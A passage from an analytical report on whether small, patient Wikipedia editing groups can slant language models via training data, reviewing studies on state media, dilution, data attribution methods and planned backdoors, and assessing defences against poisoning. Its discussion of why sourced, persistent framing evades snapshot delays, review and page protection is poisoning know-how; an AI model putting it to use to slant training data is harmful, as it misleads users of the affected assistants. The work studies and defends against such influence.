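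The effect was strongest in Chinese but spread to other languages, especially Japanese, which shares many written characters with Chinese. The researchers repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 and reached the same conclusions. The effect became smaller when they translated the post-training examples into Chinese. This agrees with Graf and colleagues' finding that post-training weakens a planted preference, and suggests that post-training reduces a slant more when it uses the language in which the model learned the slant.

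A few thousand documents probably had more influence in this experiment than they would in the training of a commercial model, because Llama 2 had little other Chinese text to counteract them and was trained on them at the very end of pretraining. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that later examples tend to have more influence. The 80 percent figure also measures how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much, so many small changes could produce it.

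In the fourth study, researchers asked GPT-3.5, a commercial model, political questions in both Chinese and English. They translated the answers into the same language and had nine assistants choose the one more favourable to the subject of the question. The assistants chose the answer originally in Chinese 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time for other questions, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions from real users, including questions people had asked ChatGPT.

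The sixth study covered 37 countries that each contain at least 70 percent of the speakers of their official language. The less free a country's press was, the more favourable the answers about its government and institutions tended to be in its own language compared with English.

The last three studies cannot show what caused the differences. Ordinary people who write in Chinese may view China's government more favourably than people who write in English, and censorship both removes critical text and promotes favourable text. Waight and colleagues accept that each study could be explained in other ways, but argue that influence from state media best explains all six together. That conclusion is reasonable for states, especially since the third study shows that state media text can have this effect.

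The commercial models in the original studies were already old when the paper appeared. Waight and colleagues later repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies with newer models and reported the results on a companion website. The main patterns remained, and the newer models completed more of the state media phrases than the older ones had. Better models and more safety training have therefore not removed these patterns, whatever their cause.

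A few volunteers lack the reach of a state. China's government can place the same wording in newspapers across the country, and other websites then copy it. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a critical mass of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and little used outside the country concerned. A small group could easily phrase its ideas consistently. It could produce a critical mass of text only on a subject about which little else has been written, and it would meet the language condition only if it edited in such a language.

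### Political stances in training data

If models absorb the balance of opinion in their training data, their own stances should resemble that balance across many issues. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* using the open model families OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They took large samples of documents from each training dataset and used other language models to find the political ones and classify their stances on eight issues, such as migration and environmental protection. For each issue, they compared the number of documents in favour with the number against.

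The researchers measured the models' own stances using 239 statements from websites that help European voters choose a party. Because models often change their answers when the wording changes, the researchers presented each statement in many wordings and collected 2,160 answers to it.

The researchers then calculated the correlation *r* between the stances in the data and those of the model. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall exactly in line. For the pretrained version of OLMo 3, *r* was 0.91 with the data from the final phase of pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning, *r* was 0.96 with the fine-tuning data. The average across all comparisons was 0.88. Pythia had the lowest value, 0.66, which was not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers.

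These correlations are high, but each is based on only eight issues, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.91 runs from 0.59 to 0.98. The four pretraining datasets were also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. Falcon 2's stances would therefore probably correlate with OLMo 3's data almost as well as with its own, so the results reveal little about which text produced which stance. Ceron and colleagues describe the relationship as an association and do not claim that changing the data would change the model proportionally.

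Their results do show that post-training does not always reduce a slant. The pretraining datasets had between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, while the fine-tuning data had 6.3. OLMo 3 took the same side on the issues before and after post-training. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the post-training data had no planted text to reinforce the preference. A slant may survive or even grow if the post-training data happens to agree with it, but it fades without that support.

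As with state media, a small group could not write nearly as much text as is involved here. A correlation across whole corpora supports the general idea that the balance of the data matters, but it cannot show that five articles would be enough to shift that balance.

### An illustration of dilution

A simple model based on the on-topic share, this time counted in documents, can help to connect these findings to a small group. It is an illustration rather than something that anyone has measured. If each of *n* slanted documents counts *w* times as much as each of the *m* other documents on the subject, the share is

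$$s = \frac{wn}{wn + m}$$

Suppose a group slants five Wikipedia articles (*n* = 5), and the developer trains on Wikipedia three times as often as on other pages (*w* = 3), as the developers of the Pile planned to do.

| Subject | Other documents (*m*) | On-topic share (*s*) |
|---|---|---|
| A minor dam | 50 | 15 / 65 = 23% |
| A famous dam | 5,000 | 15 / 5,015 = 0.3% |

To reach 23 percent for the famous dam, the group would need to slant 500 articles.

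The model rests on the assumption that a system's answers follow the proportions in its training text. An experiment in *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) roughly supports this. The researchers continued the pretraining of four language models, with 500 million to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 facts. Some passages gave the right answer (for example, that the cheetah is the fastest animal), and others gave a plausible wrong one (the tiger). They varied the share of wrong passages and recorded how often the models repeated the wrong answer.

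Usually, 25 to 35 percent of the answers were unclear. If we assume 30 percent were unclear and leave those out, the share of wrong answers among the rest is fairly close to the share of wrong text.

| Wrong passages in the added text | Wrong answers, out of all answers | Wrong answers, out of clear answers (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | 7–13% |
| 50% | 27–33% | 39–47% |
| 90% or 100% | 55–64% | 79–91% |

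The match is only approximate, and the percentages describe the added text alone. The models had learned most of these facts in their original training, which may be why the right answer kept a slight advantage when the added text was evenly split. Churina and colleagues did not post-train the models afterwards.

Their other results fit the model less well. Individual answers tended to stay the same for a long time and then change abruptly, so a small increase in the slanted share might do nothing on one question and reverse the answer to another. The models were also more easily misled about common facts than about specialised ones, which is a reason not to assume that obscure subjects are always the most exposed. However, the experiment treated every fact the same way, whereas on the real web a common fact has much more text supporting it.

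The way an assistant chooses its words also affects whether a 23 percent share is visible. If it samples in proportion to its probabilities, about one answer in four might open with the flooded villages. If it always picks the most probable opening, no answer would start that way until that framing became the most probable one, and then every answer would.

The formula also treats all text as equally easy to learn, which *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) gives reason to doubt. The study trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that followed the proportions would prefer the correct solution half the time. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters preferred it 59 percent of the time, while the smallest models did no better than chance. Correct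 solutions follow common rules, so a model can learn them as a single pattern, but it has to learn each random error separately.

The paper acknowledges that this advantage may disappear when errors are consistent with each other. Persistent framing is consistent by design, and its individual statements can all be true, so this kind of filtering is unlikely to remove it. If the other documents about the dam each emphasise something different, a group that always emphasises the villages might even have more influence than its share of the documents would suggest. Waight and colleagues' second condition, consistent phrasing, rests on a similar idea.

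The experiments on backdoors and preferences suggest that a model needs a certain number of examples before it learns anything from them. A hundred documents were not enough for even a simple backdoor. The formula doesn't account for this, so it gives 5 slanted documents among 65 the same influence as 5,000 among 65,000. Five articles about a minor dam could make up a large share of the available text about it and still have little effect on the model, especially if the developer trains on them only once. Copies on other websites, or repeated training on Wikipedia, would make an effect more likely.

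The order of the training text also matters, although the formula doesn't include it. Text near the end of training probably counts for more, as in the experiment with Llama 2, and clean text that comes later can weaken what the model learned before. Since some developers increase Wikipedia's share in the last phase of pretraining, the effective value of *w* might be higher than the number of repetitions.

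The table also assumes that none of the other documents share the group's framing. If a fraction *b* of them already do, the group's edits raise the total share of text with that framing by

$$\frac{wn + bm}{wn + m} - b = s(1 - b)$$

If half of the other documents about the minor dam already open with the villages, the edits raise the overall share from 50 to about 62 percent. The group then adds 12 percentage points instead of 23, and it reinforces a view the model would have learned anyway.

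The formula describes a pretrained model. To account for post-training, we could multiply the result by the fraction of the effect that survives, which was about 14 percent at the highest dose in the largest model Graf and colleagues tested. That would reduce the effect from 23 points to about 3 for the minor dam, and from 0.3 points to 0.04 for the famous one. The fraction for a commercial assistant could be close to zero, as it was for plain prose in that experiment, or considerably higher if nothing in post-training concerns the dam.

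## Tracing a model's answers back to particular edits

If an assistant begins its answer to a question about the dam with the flooded villages, the model may have learned to do so from Ana's sentence on Wikipedia, from a newspaper, or from hundreds of pages that each contributed a little. The fifth premise is that researchers can tell these possibilities apart.

To do so, they have to answer a counterfactual question: how would the answer differ if the sentence had been absent from the corpus and nothing else about training had changed? Let $D$ be the corpus, $z$ the document in question, and $f(D)$ a number measured on a model trained on $D$, such as the probability it gives to an answer that opens with the villages. The effect of the document is

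$$\text{effect}(z) = f(D) - f(D \setminus z)$$

where $D \setminus z$ is the corpus without that document.

This effect depends on what else the corpus contains. If five articles carry the same sentence about the recall of Tarnbeck's kettles, removing one may have no effect, even though removing all five would. For persistent framing, $z$ should therefore be all of a group's edits together.

An edit's effect also depends on chance, because developers usually start training from random numbers and shuffle the documents. Two models trained on the same corpus will therefore differ somewhat, and Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that no method can trace this part of the difference to the data. Researchers can either average over several training runs or fix every source of randomness and measure the effect on one particular model.

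### Retraining without the document

The most direct method is to train a second model without a given document and compare the two models. This needs no approximation, but finding the most influential document in a corpus of billions would take billions of training runs. Testing one known group of edits takes only one extra run, or a few to average out random variation between runs. Outside researchers still can't afford this for a large commercial model.

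Retraining is feasible with small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used 270 retrained models to check its other results. Its main model had 67 million parameters, and according to the paper, the same check would be infeasible at a larger scale on the study's budget.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the text and another on the same text without any sentences that had a chosen property, such as a particular grammatical construction. If only the first model learned the construction, it must have learned it from the removed sentences. The researchers could then check whether methods that needed less computation identified the same sentences.

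Removing text from the training data does not always stop a model from learning the pattern in it. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained without phrases like "a beautiful five days" still learned the pattern from related phrases. A model could likewise learn from articles about other dams to emphasise the flooded villages.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing a document without retraining. For a training document $z$ and a query $q$, which is the text whose prediction researchers want to explain, the usual formula is

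$$I(z, q) = \nabla_\theta L(q)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

As before, $L$ is the loss and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The formula has three parts:

- The query gradient, $\nabla_\theta L(q)$, lists how much the loss on the query would change if each parameter moved slightly.
- The document gradient, $\nabla_\theta L(z)$, lists the same for the document.
- The Hessian, $H$, describes how sharply the average loss over the whole corpus curves as the parameters move. Where it curves sharply, the other documents hold the parameters in place, so removing one document moves them very little. Multiplying by the inverse, $H^{-1}$, accounts for this.

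In a model with one parameter, the formula is ordinary multiplication and division. If the query gradient is 2, the document gradient is 3 and the Hessian is 4, the influence is 2 × 3 / 4 = 1.5. If the rest of the corpus holds the parameter ten times as firmly, the Hessian is 40 and the influence is 0.15. A positive score means that removing the document would make the model worse at predicting the query. (The actual change in loss is roughly this score divided by the number of training documents.)

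A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, too many to compute and invert, so researchers approximate it. The theory also assumes that training has brought the loss to a minimum, which rarely happens with language models. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the standard fixes for this change what the formula estimates, so the estimate no longer matches the effect of removing a document.

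Three approximations were tested against retrained models. On average, the sentences with high scores were relevant to the query, but they did not always have the property the model had learned. How often they did depended on the property, the model's size and the approximation.

Attribution is also harder when many documents repeat the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught it each one. They then checked what share of those documents each method ranked at the top. An approximation called TRAK found about 90 percent of them when each fact had one document, but less than 10 percent when each had 50 differently worded documents. A more elaborate approximation, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 percent. When the researchers added irrelevant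 documents that imitated the format of the query, TRAK found almost none of the right ones.

Persistent framing is hard to trace because a group working patiently repeats its emphasis in different words, among many other pages on the same subject. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* also warns that influence functions may miss sentences that matter only in combination.

Standard tracing methods average over all the words in a document, though usually only a few carry the relevant fact. The usual loss also gives little weight to words the model already predicts confidently, which are often the ones that state the fact. Yu and colleagues partly solved these problems by correcting for the low weight and counting only the highest-scoring words, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. A slant made by omission, however, has no particular words for this method to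 find.

### TrackStar: comparing gradients across a whole corpus

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, developed TrackStar, a simplified influence function that can search an entire pretraining corpus. It turns every document and every query into a list of numbers in four steps:

1. Compute the gradient and divide each entry by its typical size, so that a few unusually active parameters do not dominate.
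2. Compress the billions of entries into about 65,000 by random projection, which roughly preserves how similar two gradients are.
3. Reduce the weight of components that many documents or queries share, using an approximate Hessian.
4. Scale the list to length 1, so that long or unusual documents do not get high scores automatically.

The score for a document and a query is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is close to 1 if training on the document would push the model in almost the same direction as training on the query, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated.

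Chang and colleagues applied this to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its 160-billion-token corpus. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes. The largest current models have corpora around a hundred times as big as that model's.

The researchers tested TrackStar on factual questions against BM25, a standard search formula that ranks passages by shared words and doesn't use the model. BM25 was much better at finding passages that stated the fact. On a scale where 1 means that such a passage always came first, BM25 scored 0.687 and TrackStar 0.338. The researchers then trained the model for one more step on each of the top passages. Training on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11 percent on average, compared with 0.83 percent for BM25's.

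The passages that influence an answer therefore often don't state it. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, TrackStar's top passage was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. Presumably the model had associated the name with Ethiopia. Other results were noise, such as a podcast about comics that ranked first for the city where Cadillac was founded.

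BM25 may have done better partly because the questions and passages in the tests shared many words. *DATE-LM* (2025), a set of tests for attribution methods, removed this overlap and found that these methods consistently beat word matching.

### MAGIC: working backwards through training

Influence functions and TrackStar usually look only at the finished model. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, follows the training process itself:

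1. Train the model and save enough information to reconstruct its state at every step.
2. Starting from the finished model, calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on the query.
3. Go back one training step. Calculate how much each document used in that step affected the final loss, and how the model's state before that step affected it.
4. Repeat until the start of training, adding up the contributions of each document.

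Each document's score is the exact rate at which the query's loss changes as that document's weight changes. Researchers add up the scores of several documents to predict the effect of removing them all.

In tests, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of training examples, retrained the model and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. When they fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter language model with 1 percent of the examples removed, the correlation was 0.97, while older methods did no better than guessing. Predictions were less accurate when they removed 20 percent. Unlike the randomly chosen examples in these tests, a group's edits resemble one another, so their joint effect could differ considerably from the sum of their separate scores.

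MAGIC's main drawback is that each query takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as training the model. It also works only if small changes in the data lead to small, regular changes in the model, and some ordinary training methods need adjusting to meet this condition. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduced the computation by tracing combinations of queries together and estimating the individual scores. They tested this on an image classifier and a language model with only 92 million parameters.

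MAGIC is more useful when researchers don't already know which edits to examine, because if they do, retraining once without those edits takes less compute.

### Matching the words of an answer

A simpler approach is to search the training data for the words of the answer. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that does this for the open OLMo models. It finds stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. The search covers trillions of tokens and takes 4.5 seconds on average for an answer of about 450 tokens.

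A match shows that the text was in the corpus, but not that it caused the answer, because the model might have written the same words without that document. The tool can also join overlapping matches into a longer one that no document contains, according to *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026). If one page has "the reservoir drowned ancient farming" and another has "ancient farming villages", the tool could highlight Ana's whole sentence even if that sentence was never in the corpus.

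Exact matching fails when a model rewords its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a piece of code often kept the tool from ranking the true source first. The same problem arises when an assistant writes "submerged" where the source has "drowned".

Framing may leave even fewer verbatim traces. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to study a model's moral judgements and found little overlap with the training data. Of the matching tokens, 86 percent were in the model's reasoning, 12 percent in its explanation, and only about 1 percent in the judgement itself.

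All of these methods except retrieval, which leaves a visible source, require access to the training data, the model's parameters or both. Outsiders have neither for the most popular chatbots.

### Three tests on a real group's edits

Brazilek and colleagues' study is the only one found that applies these methods to the work of a real editing group, the Pro-Animal Wikipedians. They wrote 80 queries about animal welfare, such as "What is Restaurant C's chicken welfare policy?", and 90 general queries about the same organisations and people, such as "How many stores does Supermarket D have?"

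The TrackStar test used 36 animal welfare sections written by the group, each paired with another section of the same article, such as the company's history. It scored all 72 sections against every query using Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. For animal welfare queries, 68.0 percent of the five highest-scoring sections were the group's, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. For general queries, the figure was 51.7 percent, statistically indistinguishable from chance.

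The MAGIC test used a smaller model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 118 of the group's sections and 118 random passages from other Wikipedia articles. The fine-tuning was repeated five times with the documents in a different order. In every run, the ten documents with the most influence on the animal welfare queries all came from the group. On the general queries, four to six of the top ten did.

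The researchers checked the MAGIC scores by removing subsets of documents, and the predicted order of the effects matched the actual order in all ten runs (five for each set of queries). The paper reports that a perfect match would happen by chance less than once in 10²³ times, but with only five subsets per run, it would happen once in 120 times. Perfect matches in all ten runs are still convincing.

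The last test used perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely ones, so lower is better. Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the smaller Llama model on the group's sections and another on the random passages.

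| Model | Perplexity on the group's text | Perplexity on the random passages |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the group's text | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuned on the random passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

Training on the group's text resulted in 32 percent lower perplexity on that text than training on random passages (8.4 against 12.4). Brazilek and colleagues conclude from the three tests that the edits influence how language models handle animal welfare.

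### Whether the tests detect topic or framing

In every test, the group's text was about animal welfare and the comparison text was about something else. A passage on cage-free eggs should help a model predict a question about cage-free eggs, regardless of who wrote it or its slant. If a poultry company had written 118 passages praising its own barns, they might also have filled the top ten. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they would need animal welfare text by other people to tell whether the results reflect the group's framing or just the topic.

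The TrackStar test has a better control than the others because its paired sections come from the same articles. This rules out the explanation that the group edited more popular or better-written pages. But the paired sections can still differ in topic as well as framing, as when one covers a supermarket's store locations and the other covers its eggs.

TrackStar also cannot show that Llama 3.1 learned anything from the edits. Researchers can compute the gradient of any text, so a section can score highly even if it was never in the model's training data. Llama 3.1 might have trained on some of the edits, but the paper does not compare their dates with the date of the model's corpus.

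MAGIC does measure the effect of training, but the researchers trained the model themselves, on a dataset in which half of the documents came from the group. The paper's example queries are questions or search phrases without answers, so the loss appears to measure only how well the model predicts the query. A model can get better at predicting the words "Restaurant F animal welfare" without changing what it would say about Restaurant F.

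The perplexity test has a similar problem. Compared with the original model, training on the random passages reduced perplexity on those passages by 26 percent, and training on the group's text reduced perplexity on that text by 29 percent, so the group's text did not have an unusually large effect. Training on almost any text would make a model better at predicting similar text. According to the abstract, the test used held-out text (text the model had not trained on), but the methods section describes training on all 118 sections and then testing on the same sets. If so, some of the improvement is memorisation.

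A model can also get better at predicting text that expresses an attitude without adopting that attitude. For example, a model trained on speeches by both sides of a debate would predict both kinds of speech better without favoring either side.

The lead author makes much the same criticism in a companion paper. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) tested which features of writing about animals change a model's stance. They wrote pairs of short passages that described the same scene but differed in one respect, such as the use of moral vocabulary. When they applied MAGIC to these pairs, the effects shrank towards zero as they added data, and the largest ones changed direction between versions of the dataset. They explain that MAGIC had worked in the Wikipedia study because that study compared text on entirely different topics.

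Perplexity reflected the passages' vocabulary rather than their stance. Models trained on passages with moral vocabulary became better at predicting the animal welfare queries, but those passages also contained more words about animals. When Brazilek and Dunn matched the vocabulary within each pair, the difference in perplexity almost disappeared.

They then developed a more suitable test. Each of its 50 items has two answers to a question about animals. One favours animal welfare, while the other acknowledges the concern but reaches a different conclusion, and both use nearly the same vocabulary. The researchers fine-tuned models on 100 passages at a time and measured which answer in each pair the models assigned a higher probability. Nine of the ten features they studied shifted the stance of the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral, nine of the ten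 effects were in the same direction, but most were smaller and only six were statistically significant.

This is evidence that framing can change a model's stance even when the topic stays the same. However, it applies to small models trained on undiluted text, and some of the effective features are uncommon on Wikipedia. Moral vocabulary, emotion words and evaluative claims had some of the largest effects on Llama, but editors would remove most of them under Wikipedia's neutrality policy. Confident assertion, which is common in encyclopedia articles, also had a large effect.

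The test also left little room for improvement, because both models already preferred the answer favouring animal welfare in 48 of the 50 items before any fine-tuning. An assistant that argues for the welfare of hens may therefore have learned to do so from the rest of its training data.

### How far a larger corpus dilutes the edits

Brazilek and colleagues argue that the effect they measured survives in the largest commercial models with only a two- to five-fold reduction. They assume that a document's influence falls in proportion to the size of the corpus and rises with the number of times that training repeats it. They compare a corpus of 15 trillion tokens with one of 1 trillion, which they give as the training data of their small model. They also suppose that developers give Wikipedia three times the normal weight and go through the data three times:

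$$\frac{15 \text{ trillion}}{3 \times 3 \times 1 \text{ trillion}} \approx 1.7$$

The calculation wrongly starts from the small model's original corpus, which they estimate at 1 trillion tokens. They measured the effect after fine-tuning the model on 236 documents, half of them the group's.

By a rough calculation, the share of the data differs about 50-million-fold between the two situations. Assuming each of the 125 edits added 100 words, the group wrote 12,500 words, or about 17,000 tokens. That is roughly one token in 900 million in a corpus of 15 trillion. Even if training repeats the edits nine times, as Brazilek and colleagues suppose, they make up about one token in 100 million, compared with half of the data in the other situation.

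That number is too pessimistic, because most of those 15 trillion tokens aren't about restaurants or hens and don't compete with the edits. The edits' share of the text on their own topic is a better guide. In the fine-tuning data, the group's text was essentially all of the text about animal welfare. The table shows how far that share might fall for two articles, using invented amounts of other text. Each edit has 100 words, or about 133 tokens, and training repeats it nine times.

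| Subject | Tokens from the edit | Other tokens about its treatment of animals | On-topic share | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obscure animal welfare committee | 1,200 | 1,000 | 55% | 1.8-fold |
| A large restaurant chain | 1,200 | 100,000 | 1.2% | 84-fold |

The estimate of two to five could be about right for an obscure subject, but it is probably much too low for the well-known companies the group mainly targets. Even a high share may not have an effect, because a model may need more than a few examples. All the group's edits, repeated nine times, come to about 150,000 tokens spread over 115 pages. The lowest dose that Graf and colleagues gave their largest model was about 520,000 tokens on just three pairs of companies, and post-training removed most of the effect.

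The figure of nine repetitions is also doubtful. Developers often give a source extra weight by repeating it, so multiplying the weight by the number of repetitions may count the same thing twice. With three repetitions, the formula gives a five-fold dilution. Brazilek and colleagues say that every known pretraining mixture gives Wikipedia extra weight, but the developers of Olmo 3 used only 68 percent of the Wikipedia and Wikibooks text they had. At that rate, the formula gives a 22-fold dilution. For Soofi S, which trained on a typical English article about six times, it gives a 2.5-fold dilution.

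Brazilek and colleagues offer further reasons to expect a lasting effect. One is the reinforcement from other sources discussed earlier, which also makes it harder to attribute the effect to the edits. Another is that larger models memorise more of their training data, but that applies to news reports as much as to the edits.

The third reason is that the edits appear in articles that already cover a company in detail, which should help the model connect the company with animal welfare. This is plausible but untested. It might matter for a general question such as "What is Restaurant C known for?", because an encyclopedia article is one of the few texts written to answer it.

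Brazilek and colleagues write that the largest models have already trained on the pages that the group edited. That is very likely, but some of the copies in the training data may predate the edits.

### An experiment that would settle it

To find out whether the edits change what an assistant says, researchers could pretrain matched models with and without them. A good design would also separate framing from topic, which takes three versions of each of the 115 pages:

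- the page with the group's edit;
- the page without it;
- the page with a passage of the same length about the same company and animal welfare, written from the same range of sources by people who have no connection to the cause.

Researchers could divide the pages at random into three sets and train three models, rotating the versions so that each page appears in a different version in each model. This would be better than comparing one model trained on all the edited pages with another trained on none, because any difference between those two might be due to chance differences in training.

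| Pages | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | With the edit | Without it | Independent passage |
| Set 2 | Without it | Independent passage | With the edit |
| Set 3 | Independent passage | With the edit | Without it |

A general tendency of one model to talk about animals would then affect all three versions equally and largely cancel out.

The rest of the corpus, the order of the documents and the starting parameters should be the same for all three models. The researchers would also have to find copies of the edited passages on other websites, along with any quiz questions or rewritten articles based on them, and change those to match. Otherwise the "without" version would still contain the edit in another form.

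After identical post-training, each model would answer open questions that don't mention animals, such as "Tell me about Restaurant C." Raters who did not know which model had written an answer would record whether it mentioned animal welfare, how early, and whether it favoured the company or its critics. The vocabulary-matched test from Brazilek and Dunn could measure the models' general stance, but it is less suitable for comparing individual pages. Testing the models before and after post-training would show how much of any effect post-training removes.

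Let $y_i$ be the score for page $i$, such as the percentage of answers that mention animal welfare. The average effect of the edits is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{115}\sum_{i=1}^{115}\left(y_i^{\text{with}} - y_i^{\text{without}}\right)$$

If random variation in training gives the difference for a single page a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (an invented figure), the standard error of the average is 20/√115, or about 1.9 points. An average effect of 5 or 6 points would then be clearly distinguishable from zero, but an effect of 1 point would not. Repeating the three runs with different starting parameters would reduce the uncertainty.

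If the edited pages and the independent passages had the same effect, the group would have made models talk about animal welfare more, but its framing would have added nothing. If the edited pages led to answers more critical of the companies than the independent passages did, the framing would have had an effect of its own. If neither changed the answers compared with the unedited pages, any effect would be too small to detect at that scale.

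The comparison could miss effects that spread from page to page. If an edit about one supermarket changes how a model describes another, the model's answers about the "without" pages will also shift, and the difference will look too small. A fourth model trained with no edits would help to reveal this.

Cost is the main obstacle, since only a few organisations can afford to pretrain a large assistant three or four times. Researchers could use a smaller model and corpus, but the edits might then make up too large a share of the text. If a random sample of 5.6 billion tokens happened to include every edit, the edits would be about 2,700 times as concentrated as in 15 trillion tokens. Keeping every document about the 115 subjects and sampling only from the rest would preserve the edits' share of the text about those subjects. Adding the edits at the end of an existing model's training would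 be cheaper still, but would probably exaggerate their effect, because text seen late in training tends to have more influence.

Researchers could also use a natural experiment, which requires no training. They could choose an open model whose Wikipedia snapshot dates from about halfway through the group's campaign, then compare its answers about pages the group had already edited with its answers about pages the group had not yet reached. This evidence would be weaker because the group may have started with the companies that had the worst animal welfare records, which a model would describe more critically anyway. A second model from before the campaign would help correct for this bias.

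## What Wikipedia and model developers can do

Most defences against vandalism and data poisoning are designed to catch edits that are brief, crude or against the rules, and persistent framing need not be any of these. The table shows how well each defence would probably work against patient contributors who cite good sources and follow Wikipedia's rules.

| Defence | Status | Effect on patient, sourced framing | Whom it would wrongly penalise |
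|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed or randomised snapshots | Proposed | Almost none | Almost nobody |
| Review before publication | Deployed and tested | Little | Newcomers |
| Restricting pages to experienced accounts | Deployed, partly tested | Little, and may protect a slant | Experts with new accounts |
| Topic bans | Deployed | Only if contributors misbehave | People who are right but rude |
| Capping a topic's share of someone's edits | Deployed | Some | Specialists |
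| Outside review of small editions | Deployed | Can be strong, but late | Honest local editors |
| Filtering by provenance or page history | Proposed | Little | Anyone who adds recent facts |
| Removing whole sources and topics | Deployed | Strong, but removes the subject too | Honest writers on the same topics |
| Comparing language editions | Used in research | Can expose a slant | Editions with better local knowledge |
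| Splitting the data and voting | Tested on images | Strong only if each person has one account | Experts on niche subjects |
| Auditing the finished model | Methods tested in research | Can reveal a shift | Nobody directly |

### Snapshots and review before publication

Carlini and colleagues proposed two ways to keep short-lived edits out of snapshots. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over a longer period, so that nobody could predict when a particular article would be copied. English Wikipedia's editors took about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so spreading the copying over 24 hours would protect about 90 percent of articles (1 − 2.5/24). Alternatively, Wikipedia could delay releasing each snapshot and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50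 to 90 percent.

Neither change would do much about a sentence that lasts for years. If editors remove such sentences at a constant rate of 0.1 per year, a one-day delay would catch about 0.03 percent of them. A one-year delay would catch only about 10 percent and leave the snapshot a year out of date. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that gradual changes that look valid to human reviewers would need more sophisticated solutions.

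Some Wikipedia editions use software called FlaggedRevs, which shows most readers the latest approved version of a page instead of the newest one. Edits by new or unregistered users wait for a trusted editor's approval. Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, studied 17 editions before and after they adopted it. Visible bad edits by unregistered and first-time editors fell sharply, but those by registered editors who had edited before showed no statistically significant change. The system therefore had little effect on the group most patient contributors would belong to.

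Newcomers' estimated chance of returning to edit fell by only about 2 percent. But reviewing takes a lot of work. German Wikipedia has enough volunteers to deal with nearly all waiting edits within a day, but a small edition may not. The Wikimedia Foundation has paused new installations of the system since 2017. The system would help with training data only if developers copied the approved versions.

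### Restricting who can edit

Administrators can limit a contested page to accounts that are at least 30 days old and have made at least 500 edits. Editors have used this restriction heavily on articles about the war between Russia and Ukraine. One editor interviewed for *Wikipedia in Wartime* said these articles were so locked down that it was hard to think of examples of disruption.

A contributor who makes two edits a day reaches 500 in just over eight months, a short time for someone who plans to work for years. Others can reach the threshold faster by making many trivial edits. According to The Jerusalem Post, English Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee accused some editors of encouraging others to game the rule in this way. The restriction can also keep out the people most likely to object. For example, a hydrologist who opens an account to correct a slanted article about a dam cannot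 edit the page directly.

In *Protection from Evil and Good*, Ruprechter, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of a milder restriction, which requires editors to have an account that is at least four days old and has made at least ten edits. They compared 24,154 articles for which administrators had granted protection requests with similar articles for which they had refused them. Protection slightly improved high-quality articles but made low-quality ones worse by about 4 percent of a standard deviation, apparently because it kept out people who would have improved them. The researchers warn that this could be a serious problem for niche topics, which already attract few contributions.

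The quality measure counts features such as sections and references, so a slanted article with forty footnotes would score well. It can't show whether page protection makes articles more balanced.

Protecting a page might reduce slant indirectly if it changed how many people worked on the page, but the evidence is mixed. *Peer-Produced Moderation* (Ajmani, Vincent and Chancellor, 2023) found a large drop in the number of editors on protected articles about internet culture. In a later blog post on the research, Ajmani (2023) reports that the number could rise or fall by a lot, and that the team could not predict which.

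### Bans, caps and outside review

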